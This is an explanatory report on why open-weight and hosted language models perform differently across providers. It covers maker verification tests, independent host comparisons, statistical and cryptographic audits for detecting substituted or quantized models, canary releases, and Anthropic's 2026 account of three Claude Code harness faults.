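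The engineer assembled a prompt by hand and sent it to the model, bypassing vLLM's chat formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so vLLM had been building the prompt incorrectly. A Kimi prompt should end with a marker for the start of the model's turn, which an option in Moonshot's formatting code adds. For security, vLLM passes formatting code only the options that the code declares by name. Moonshot's code accepted this option through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.

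The second fault affected conversations in which an earlier tool call had no accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. Moonshot's chat template was written for plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt, which disrupted the model's output.

The third was in the parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output. Kimi labels a call in a form such as "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes imitated them. vLLM's parser expected a full stop in the label, so it discarded these valid calls. Moonshot's official service avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before they reach the model.

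After Moonshot corrected its template files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The F1 score was now 0.84, above Moonshot's rough pass mark, but 24% of the tool calls still failed the format check. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from generating calls to tools the request does not offer, but vLLM had no equivalent.

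The study supports Moonshot's claim that a maker's tests can find faults that hosts miss, but it weakens the idea that hosts are always to blame. Part of the fix for the first two faults was in Moonshot's own files. The official service's perfect record was also partly due to software that did not come with the weights, so a host could download the model, follow the instructions and still fail.

### Tests from MiniMax and OpenAI

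MiniMax, another Chinese maker of open-weight models, has a similar test with only 102 prompts. According to EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier*, a correct deployment should score at least 0.98 both for calling tools when expected and for formatting the calls. The test also checks for stray Russian characters, phrases that repeat four or more times, and replies in which the model reasons but never answers. MiniMax records in advance whether the model should call a tool, so a host does not lose marks merely for differing from MiniMax's own service.

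OpenAI included a compatibility test with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss* guides explain how to verify an implementation. This leaves the testing to the host or the customer. Willison's *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac* describes running part of the suite on a laptop, where the smaller gpt-oss model took about three and a half hours to answer 30 contest problems eight times each.

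### What comparisons of hosts have found

Moonshot published its K2 results separately for each host. The lowest early scores for similarity to the official service were about 50%, according to smitchaudhary, and scores had improved by late 2025.

Independent testers found similar gaps for other models. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, through the 2025 AIME mathematics contest 32 times on each host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the median scores on two dates.

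| Host | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and used "medium" for every request. A customer who asked for high effort got a normal reply and no error message. Microsoft fixed the fault within days of the published comparison. CompactifAI scored low for a different reason. The company sells heavily compressed versions of models.

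In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) argues that hosts need time to get a new model running well. Clark, who works for the router OpenRouter, notes that the spread in scores for gpt-oss-120b had narrowed considerably by September. Clark also doubts that any host on OpenRouter has ever lowered quality on purpose.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* likewise found that hosts handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Epoch, a research group, ran the GPQA science questions four times on each host. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, so a low score may partly reflect an overloaded server. Other replies were empty or cut off.

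Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly, but requests sent through OpenRouter hit usage limits and produced truncated replies. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting correctly from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A maker that tests only the direct connection to each host would miss both problems.

In August 2026, a year after the gpt-oss release, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each host with a reference model on its own servers, and some gaps remained. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a hard tool-calling test, while the reference scored 37%. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on reply length scored at most half as high as the reference on difficult academic questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference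 within the margin of error.

Many of these gaps came from ordinary mistakes and restrictive settings. Oliva (2026) reports in *Auto Exacto* that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls, and more often blames parsers. This favours the maker's approach, since a maker can help hosts correct a parser or setting once a test reveals the fault.

Li and colleagues measured the service that hosts provide, including their prices and the request formats they accept. Most prices for popular models were within 5% of the maker's own, but speed varied much more. Nearly 5% of requests were slow at some hosts, compared with less than 0.3% at others with over a million calls. Some hosts returned a success code with an empty reply or an error message, so a customer's software could mistake a failure for an answer.

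The study found that routing requests among hosts cut the cost of one model by 37.8%. This doesn't show that customers got the same quality for less money, because the study doesn't establish whether the hosts ran identical weights or gave equally good answers. Several of the researchers work for the routing service that supplied the data, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

### Objections to the maker's tests

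Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it is judging its competitors when it tests other hosts. Its 2025 announcement presented the test as a tool for transparency but also promoted Moonshot's own interface, citing an outside evaluation by Andon Labs. The tool-call test also treats Moonshot's service as the standard, so a host that made better decisions about when to search would lose marks for them.

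Publishing the code and half the conversations is a partial answer, because a host can rerun the test and dispute its result. Moonshot's repairs to shared software also help its competitors. A neutral reference goes further. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* lists the chips, software versions and main launch settings behind each reference model, and the index scores the maker's own service alongside the others. DeepSeek's service scored slightly above the reference. Artificial Analysis has since extended the index to a newer Moonshot model, and its *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 11 hosts.

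Another objection is that hosts can prepare for a public test. Some preparation is harmless, since a host that fixes its parser to pass has also fixed it for customers. But a host might also recognize the test conversations and send them to a better copy of the model. Moonshot could check for this by scoring the published and unpublished conversations separately, because a host that recognized only the published ones would do worse on the unpublished ones.

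Real traffic is harder to prepare for. Since August 2025, OpenRouter has checked whether customers' tool calls are validly formatted, use a tool that was offered, and have contents that fit the tool. Customers differ from host to host, so Clark also compares hosts within a single application and reduces the influence of large customers.

Checking real calls can also miss faults. The current error rate in OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation counts only requests that ended in a tool call, so in the first vLLM run it would have counted the 30 invalid calls among 248 and missed the thousand or so calls that the model should have made but didn't. When OpenRouter originally selected hosts in 2025, it also considered how often each one called tools, which could reveal such a fault. Outsiders can also use statistical audits to detect a host that has changed the model.

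The remaining objection is that a test shows a host's performance only on the day it runs. Azure's score rose 13 points in five days in August 2025, and a host's score can fall as quickly. Artificial Analysis dates its results, retests periodically or when a host asks, and states that it does not offer live monitoring. Moonshot would have to run a 15-hour suite frequently to keep its leaderboard more current, although it could run the five-minute image test and a sample of the tool-call conversations far more often.

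OpenRouter comes closer to continuous testing. Its system recalculates each host's standing about every five minutes and moves hosts that perform unusually poorly to the back of the queue. Oliva reports that in the first two days of wider use in March 2026, tool-call errors fell from roughly 8% to 1% for two GLM models and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b.

The benchmark part of that system reacts much more slowly because OpenRouter combines each host's results over 32 days, so a host that breaks today keeps much of its old score for a while. OpenRouter also sets the pass mark from the median host's score during roughly the first three weeks of testing. If most hosts installed the same faulty version of vLLM in those weeks, the median would be too low and none of them would stand out. A comparison with the maker's official service could still expose the fault, unless the maker's own servers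 had it too.

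## The view that outsiders should audit what is served

A host that serves a damaged or cheaper version of a model has little reason to disclose it. The host may never have looked for the fault, or may have found it and said nothing. If it swapped in a smaller model on purpose, it saves money on every request. People who favour outside audits want someone with no stake in the result, such as a customer, a researcher or a regulator, to check what the host serves without relying on the host's claims.

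*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a host could substitute one model for another. The host could charge for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but run the one with 70 billion, or a quantized copy of the larger model. It could also divert requests to another model only when its servers are busy, perhaps without intending to deceive anyone. The customer's bill would be the same in each case.

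Hosts have volunteered little about changes to the models they serve. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models and found that only two had disclosed optimizations that alter a model's output. The next summer, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked several hosts about suspected changes, as they report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Silence doesn't prove cheating, but an audit doesn't need to establish motive, because a careless installation harms the customer as much as a dishonest one.

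An auditor can always read the replies. Some hosts also return log probabilities, and a cooperative host could supply much more, such as the random seed behind each reply. More access generally lets the auditor detect smaller changes with fewer requests. The auditor also needs something to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, this can be a reference copy running on the auditor's own machine. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model like Claude, so they usually have to compare the service with its own past behaviour.

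### Comparing two collections of replies

Gao and colleagues treat the audit as an old problem in statistics, which is to decide whether two collections of samples came from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to the reference model, collects several replies to each, and calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = (average similarity among the reference's replies) + (average similarity among the host's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two collections)

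The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose that the reference model completes a sentence with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the host's model with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Two of the three words match within each collection, and an average of 0.5 words match between the collections, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both collections came from one model, replies would match as often between the collections as within them, and the distance would be close to 0.

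Chance alone will produce some distance between the two sets of replies. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle all the replies into two random piles, calculate the distance again, and repeat this hundreds of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models that they had quantized or had watermarked by adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and an average of ten replies per prompt. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32.

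The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, each one model at one host. To avoid penalizing hosts for using 16-bit numbers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the FP16 reference. Eleven failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

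A failed test shows that the replies differ, but not that they are worse. Gao and colleagues compared the distances with differences in accuracy on a set of programming problems and found only a moderate relationship (*R*² = 0.39). For example, the distance between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B was large even though their accuracy was almost equal. Both failed nearly every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other produced strings of exclamation marks.

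### Ranking one live reply among many

Ordinary customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, and a host charges for every repetition. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the host only once and to a local reference model 100 times. They score every reply by how unusual its tokens are. At each position, they rank the whole vocabulary by the reference model's probabilities, with the most likely token at rank 1. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply containing only rank-1 tokens scores 0.

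The auditor then ranks the host's reply among the other 100. If it scores higher than 70 of them, its percentile is 0.70. When the host runs the same model, its reply is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A damaged model may use more tokens that rank low in the reference model, which would push the percentiles towards 1.

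The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles depart from an even spread. For *n* percentiles sorted from lowest to highest, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it calculates

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

With four prompts, perfectly evenly spread percentiles would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Percentiles of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of about 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give about 0.61. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit, taken from real ChatGPT conversations.

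They simulated hosts that replaced anything from none to all of their replies, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the averages were 39%, 59% and 64%, each higher than model equality testing achieved with the same number of requests. For 8-bit versions, they were only 5% to 13%, compared with the 5% false alarm rate the test allows. The test was much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safety rules, averaging 86% to 90%.

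One of their live audits shows how a trivial difference can cause a test to flag a service. Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's service for a Mistral model every time, while the rank-based test found no significant difference. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position, so almost nothing matched. When the researchers put the space back, model equality testing flagged the service 21% of the time.

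### What the text alone does not reveal

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of auditing from replies alone and found all of them weak at detecting quantization. Earlier researchers had used classifiers to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but these classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit version. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family and maker, and a system prompt could change the answer. Comparing greedy replies also failed, because across 100 prompts the hosts' replies never matched those from the researchers' own machines word for word.

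Benchmark scores were hardly more informative. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. The 8-bit version did better on GPQA. These results also suggest that some customers would lose little from such a substitution, at least on tasks like these, although they would still not get what they paid for.

A host that replaces only some replies is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a model with replies from its 8-bit version. When one reply in five came from the 8-bit version, model equality testing flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest host. For a smaller model, the test's power stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median power of 77.4%, but that figure also covers 4-bit versions and watermarks.

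The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares a very small Qwen model in 16-bit and 4-bit form. On a prompt that allowed many different answers, an auditor could detect the 4-bit version from a single reply 42% of the time. If a host used the 4-bit version for a tenth of its requests, the auditor would need about 72 replies to detect it. On a prompt with few plausible answers, the single-reply detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

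*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, argues that a fair audit has to allow for the undocumented settings that honest hosts use. To do this, the paper distinguishes an unusual setting, which shifts the whole batch of replies, from occasional substitution, which leaves a few odd replies among normal ones.

### Watching prompts that are almost tied

An auditor can look for prompts on which even a tiny change in the model has a visible effect, instead of collecting more text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that uses prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost the same score. It records how often each token appears and checks later whether those frequencies have changed.

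Low temperatures make this work by magnifying small gaps between scores. If two tokens' scores differ by *d*, the leading token's share is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)). The table shows the effect of increasing *d* by 0.05, first for tied tokens and then for a pair with a clear favourite.

| Temperature | Tied tokens: gap goes from 0 to 0.05 | Clear favourite: gap goes from 1 to 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 51% | 73% to 74% |
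| 0.1 | 50% to 62% | 99.995% to 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 99% | No visible change |

At a temperature of 0.1, the tied tokens go from an even split to 62/38, which an auditor could confirm with a few hundred requests. At a temperature of 1, the split would be 51/49, and the auditor would need many thousands. But when one token is far ahead, lowering the temperature hides the change.

To find ties, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties would be almost impossible without rounding, which gives many tokens equal scores. Variation between batches then changes which tied token ranks first. The researchers searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 hosts, and found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of the endpoints.

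Chauvin and colleagues had earlier monitored a smaller set of endpoints. They chose 53 with suitable prompts from 93 candidates and watched them for 23 days, normally sending five prompts three times each per day. Eight endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. Public records directly confirm only one of these changes. Together AI reported in its changelog that on 29 January it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Two more changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two other hosts. The researchers suggest a link with a redirection that Together had announced for that model six days before, but they have no confirmation from either host. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

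The four-day rule helps to exclude accidents. Three draws from an even two-way tie all agree one time in four, so a single prompt would often raise a false alarm. All five prompts would raise one on the same day about once in a thousand days. However, the rule also means that the survey would not have counted a fault that an engineer fixed after three days.

Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. It is this cheap because B3IT checks only the first token of a reply, which also means it can miss a fault that appears only in long answers. It didn't work for Amazon's gpt-oss endpoints, which hide the model's reasoning and therefore the first token. When B3IT detects a change, the auditor still has to find out whether the cause was a new model, a different chip or a harmless software update.

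### Tracking log probabilities

A reply shows only which token the sampler chose, while log probabilities show how close the alternatives were. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a host the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These numbers fluctuate between identical requests, so the test compares averages. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in one period and *b*ᵢ its average in another, the test statistic for *n* tokens is

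*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 yesterday, and −0.53, −1.10 and −3.10 today. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20, so their mean, *S*, is 0.11. The auditor then shuffles the two days' results, as in model equality testing, to see how often chance would produce a value at least that large.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are trained further (fine-tuned), some have random noise added to their weights, and some have a share of their weights deleted. The smallest changes are a single training step on one conversation and the deletion of about one weight in a thousand. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models and compared three methods by AUC, the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one.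 Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the deletion of one weight in a thousand, whereas model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. In a later, larger version of the benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year without using log probabilities.

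The researchers also watched 189 endpoints at ten hosts every hour for more than four months. They raised an alarm only when *S* exceeded its usual level by at least 12 standard deviations, and still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models. None of the hosts they contacted about the earlier changes confirmed one, so it is uncertain how many changes were real and how many affected quality. At one host, Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

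A method this sensitive will flag many changes that no customer would notice. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that an auditor use it as a cheap first check to decide when to run a fuller test. That makes sense, since a fuller test is expensive to run all the time. They mention an earlier project that benchmarked five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The main obstacle is access. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and a March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues lists Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock among the companies that did not offer them. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI made one-token tests of GPT-4.1 models more expensive on OpenRouter, though not on its own interface, by requiring at least 16 tokens of output.

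### Audits that need the host's help

Random sampling causes much of the difficulty in comparing replies. Most of that randomness disappears if the host and the auditor use the same seed, the number that starts a random number generator. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use shared seeds to check replies token by token. Many serving programs add random noise to every token's score and choose the token with the highest total. In the Token-DiFR method, the auditor runs the prompt and the host's reply through a reference model, adds the same noise, and checks whether each of the host's tokens has the highest total. If a token does not, its Token-DiFR score is the gap between its total and the highest one.

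Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, token A has a score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while token B has a score of 1.5 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the host should have returned B. If it returned A, the margin is 0.3. Rounding may explain one margin of this size but would not explain a large margin or a long run of small ones.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit models from unquantized ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) after 300 tokens of output, roughly a page of text. Subtler changes, such as storing the cache in 8 bits, took thousands of tokens to detect. The researchers also simulated a faulty sampler that chose at random between the two likeliest tokens 1% of the time. On the hardest of their models, the standard version of the test did not detect this fault, but a version that used only the largest margins detected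 it within 10,000 tokens.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its scores. The host compresses them into a short fingerprint and sends it with the reply, and the auditor compares it with one from the reference model. This detects 4-bit quantization after two tokens. But the host has to modify its software, and the fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, not that the sampler chose the tokens correctly.

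At temperature 0 there is no random noise, so outsiders can use Token-DiFR without any help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used it to check five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the BF16 reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit model's, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. They warn that a high divergence score indicates a different configuration but does not measure quality.

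The choice of reference also affects the result. For one Qwen model, an unmodified copy running in Hugging Face's software differed from the vLLM reference about as much as a copy with an 8-bit cache did. Someone has to decide whether that much variation is acceptable, because statistics can't determine it.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which program and weights they are running. When they ran a small Llama model this way on an NVIDIA H100, it produced just under 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. A valid certificate also doesn't rule out wrong answers, because the certified program can contain a bug.

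### Proving a sample of replies

In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) object that this hardware protection for GPUs exists only on certain NVIDIA chips, which excludes hosts that use Google's TPUs or Amazon's own chips. They propose an audit that works on any chip and could cover closed models. The host publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, which fixes the weights it claims to use without revealing them. As it answers requests, it records the scores behind each token and sends a commitment to those too. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after the reply has arrived. The proof shows how far the recorded scores were from those of the committed model.

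Rounding rarely causes a large distance, but quantization does so more often. For Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of tokens exceeded a chosen threshold in BF16, compared with 1.7% in an 8-bit format.

Proving a reply took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so the auditor can check only a small sample. Guo and colleagues argue that a sample is enough because a host that cheats to save money has to do it often. They assume that a dishonest host deviates on at least 10% of requests. Suppose the test exposes only 1% of the altered replies it examines and never accuses an honest host. Each audited request then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of exposing a cheat. For a 95% chance of catching the host, the auditor needs

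*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000 requests

A large service may answer billions of requests a day, so 3,000 proofs add almost nothing to its costs. Keeping the records slowed the researchers' own servers by 1% or less.

The 10% assumption fits fraud better than accidents. The routing fault in Claude, for example, began at 0.8%. If a host deviated on only 1% of requests, the same calculation would require about 30,000 proofs. The commitment binds the host to one set of weights, but it doesn't show that these are the weights the company evaluated before launch. The design avoids trusted GPUs, but the prototype still relied on trusted hardware because it produced its proofs inside a sealed area of an ordinary processor.

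### Closed models and their resellers

When another company resells a closed model, an auditor can use the maker's own interface as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares the two using a fingerprint based on the limits of what each model knows. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions and did not reject any endpoint when comparing it with itself. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) takes a similar approach with 16 models, including several from the Claude and GPT families, and also estimates the share of requests a reseller diverts to another model.

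Other researchers have looked for evidence beyond the wording of the answer. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a hosted model chooses each available tool, a statistical method similar to Moonshot's tool-call test. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the summaries that some services return in place of a model's full reasoning.

These audits can expose a reseller who swaps the model, but they can't show that the maker's own service is sound, because they use that service as the reference. If the maker's servers develop a fault, a reseller who still runs the healthy version could appear to be the faulty one. Outsiders can also compare the official service with its own past output, but if they recorded that baseline during a fault, the degraded output would pass and the repaired service would be flagged.

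KBF is also designed to tolerate ordinary differences in deployment, which makes false accusations less likely but may cause it to miss mild damage to the right model. Log probability tracking detects almost any change but doesn't identify the cause. An auditor who wants to catch both substitution and damage will probably need both kinds of test, followed by a check of the model's answers.

### When a host can recognize a test

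An audit is informative only if the host treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. A host could recognize tests that use most of these methods, as it could with Moonshot's public suite. Cai and colleagues consider fixed benchmark questions especially vulnerable to this.

One defence is to make test requests look ordinary, so Zhu and colleagues draw their prompts from real conversations and send each one to the host only once. Another is to keep replacing the prompts, as KBF does. IMMACULATE's guarantee holds only if the host cannot pick out the auditor's requests beforehand. Chauvin and colleagues add that treating tests differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught doing so would hurt a host's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

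These methods do not stop a host that is determined to cheat. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a host that knows exactly how it works, and Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method yet works reliably against such an opponent. The cheapest methods are also among the easiest to spot, because they send requests that few customers would, such as a single letter every hour. This matters much less when the fault is an accident, like Microsoft's outdated copy of vLLM, because the host then has no reason to treat a test differently from a customer's request.

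## The view that staged releases and user reports do more than exhaustive tests

Canary prompts, benchmarks and audits depend on requests that somebody has to write, pay for and keep up to date. Customers already send far more varied requests down every path a company sells, and some complain when the replies get worse. A company might therefore find more faults for its money by releasing changes slowly, undoing bad ones quickly and taking complaints seriously than by testing every path continuously.

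Raindrop, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, argues for this view. Its *Thoughts on Evals* recommends keeping about 100 test cases, enough to check that a change doesn't cause known problems or take the service down, then shipping the change to a small sample of users and watching for trouble. Warning signs include thumbs-down ratings, requests to regenerate a reply, and events that small models pick out of the traffic, such as an agent stuck in a loop. Raindrop says teams mostly add tests for failures they have already found, so a test set becomes a list of known problems.

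Raindrop admits it has an incentive to argue this, and it gives no figures for the cost of each fault found. It also says it needs evaluations to change its own product without breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google practise parts of the approach, but they also run extensive tests and do not propose to replace them.

### Most outages follow a change

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* lists the eight most common triggers of its outages between 2010 and 2017, based on thousands of postmortems. New software versions triggered 37% of them and configuration changes 31%. If two-thirds of faults follow a company's own changes, the best time to look for them is in the hours after each change. The three Claude faults of 2025 also began with changes to servers or code.

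Google's figures cover outages in ordinary software, which are usually easier to notice than a fluent wrong answer. The share could differ for silent failures in language models.

Even a change that looks harmless can cause an outage. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a caching change that engineers were fairly sure was safe, but that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. Google now advises giving every change a canary release. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the traffic app Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. That would be a large share for one practice, but other defences would still have to deal with the remaining three-quarters.

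### How a canary release works

In a canary release, a few servers get the new version and the rest keep the old one as a control group. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests fail. Engineers could easily overlook a rise of that size in the overall error rate, so they have to chart each version separately. If the new version does worse than the old one, they roll those servers back to the old version.

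Google advises running one canary release at a time, because overlapping releases can distort each other's results. The release should also cover busy hours, since performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Engineers should compare perhaps a dozen measures at most. If they include noisy measures, false alarms may lead people to ignore the process.

Measures are harder to choose when the service is a language model. Google's example service uses HTTP status codes and response times, which a silent failure may not change. A company serving a model has to compare measures that track quality more closely, such as test scores, ratings or how often users ask for another attempt.

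Some faults also take time to appear. A soak period limits a change to a small group for a set time before the company releases it more widely. A fault that affects only conversations resumed after an hour, for example, can't show up in the first 50 minutes.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Users began complaining in March 2026 that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic reported on 23 April that it had found three causes, all in the harness, the software around the model. They also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The API, through which customers' own programs reach the model, and the inference layer worked normally throughout, so canary prompts sent straight to the API would have kept passing while Claude Code's users got worse results.

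| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, "medium" was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained why in an in-product message. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company eventually reversed the change. More testing might not have prevented this mistake, because Anthropic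 had already measured the drop in intelligence and accepted it, and it was users who told the company they preferred slower, better answers.

The second change concerned sessions idle for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. After an idle hour, the service has discarded its cached calculations and has to process the whole conversation again, which can be expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an Anthropic engineer's extreme example, a session with 900,000 tokens. To reduce the cost, Anthropic meant to remove the old reasoning once, when the user came back.

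Because of a bug, the program removed Claude's earlier reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks for three edits. By the third, Claude can see the first edit but not its reasons for making it. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude can also lose its reasoning about the current task. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

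The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that opens a fresh session would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from staff. One changed how messages queued on servers used only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic says the people who used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples online made it possible to identify and fix the problems.

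The third change, meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This supports more thorough testing, since the same evaluation could have stopped the change before release.

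Customers who keep their own logs can give a company much better evidence than a general complaint. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

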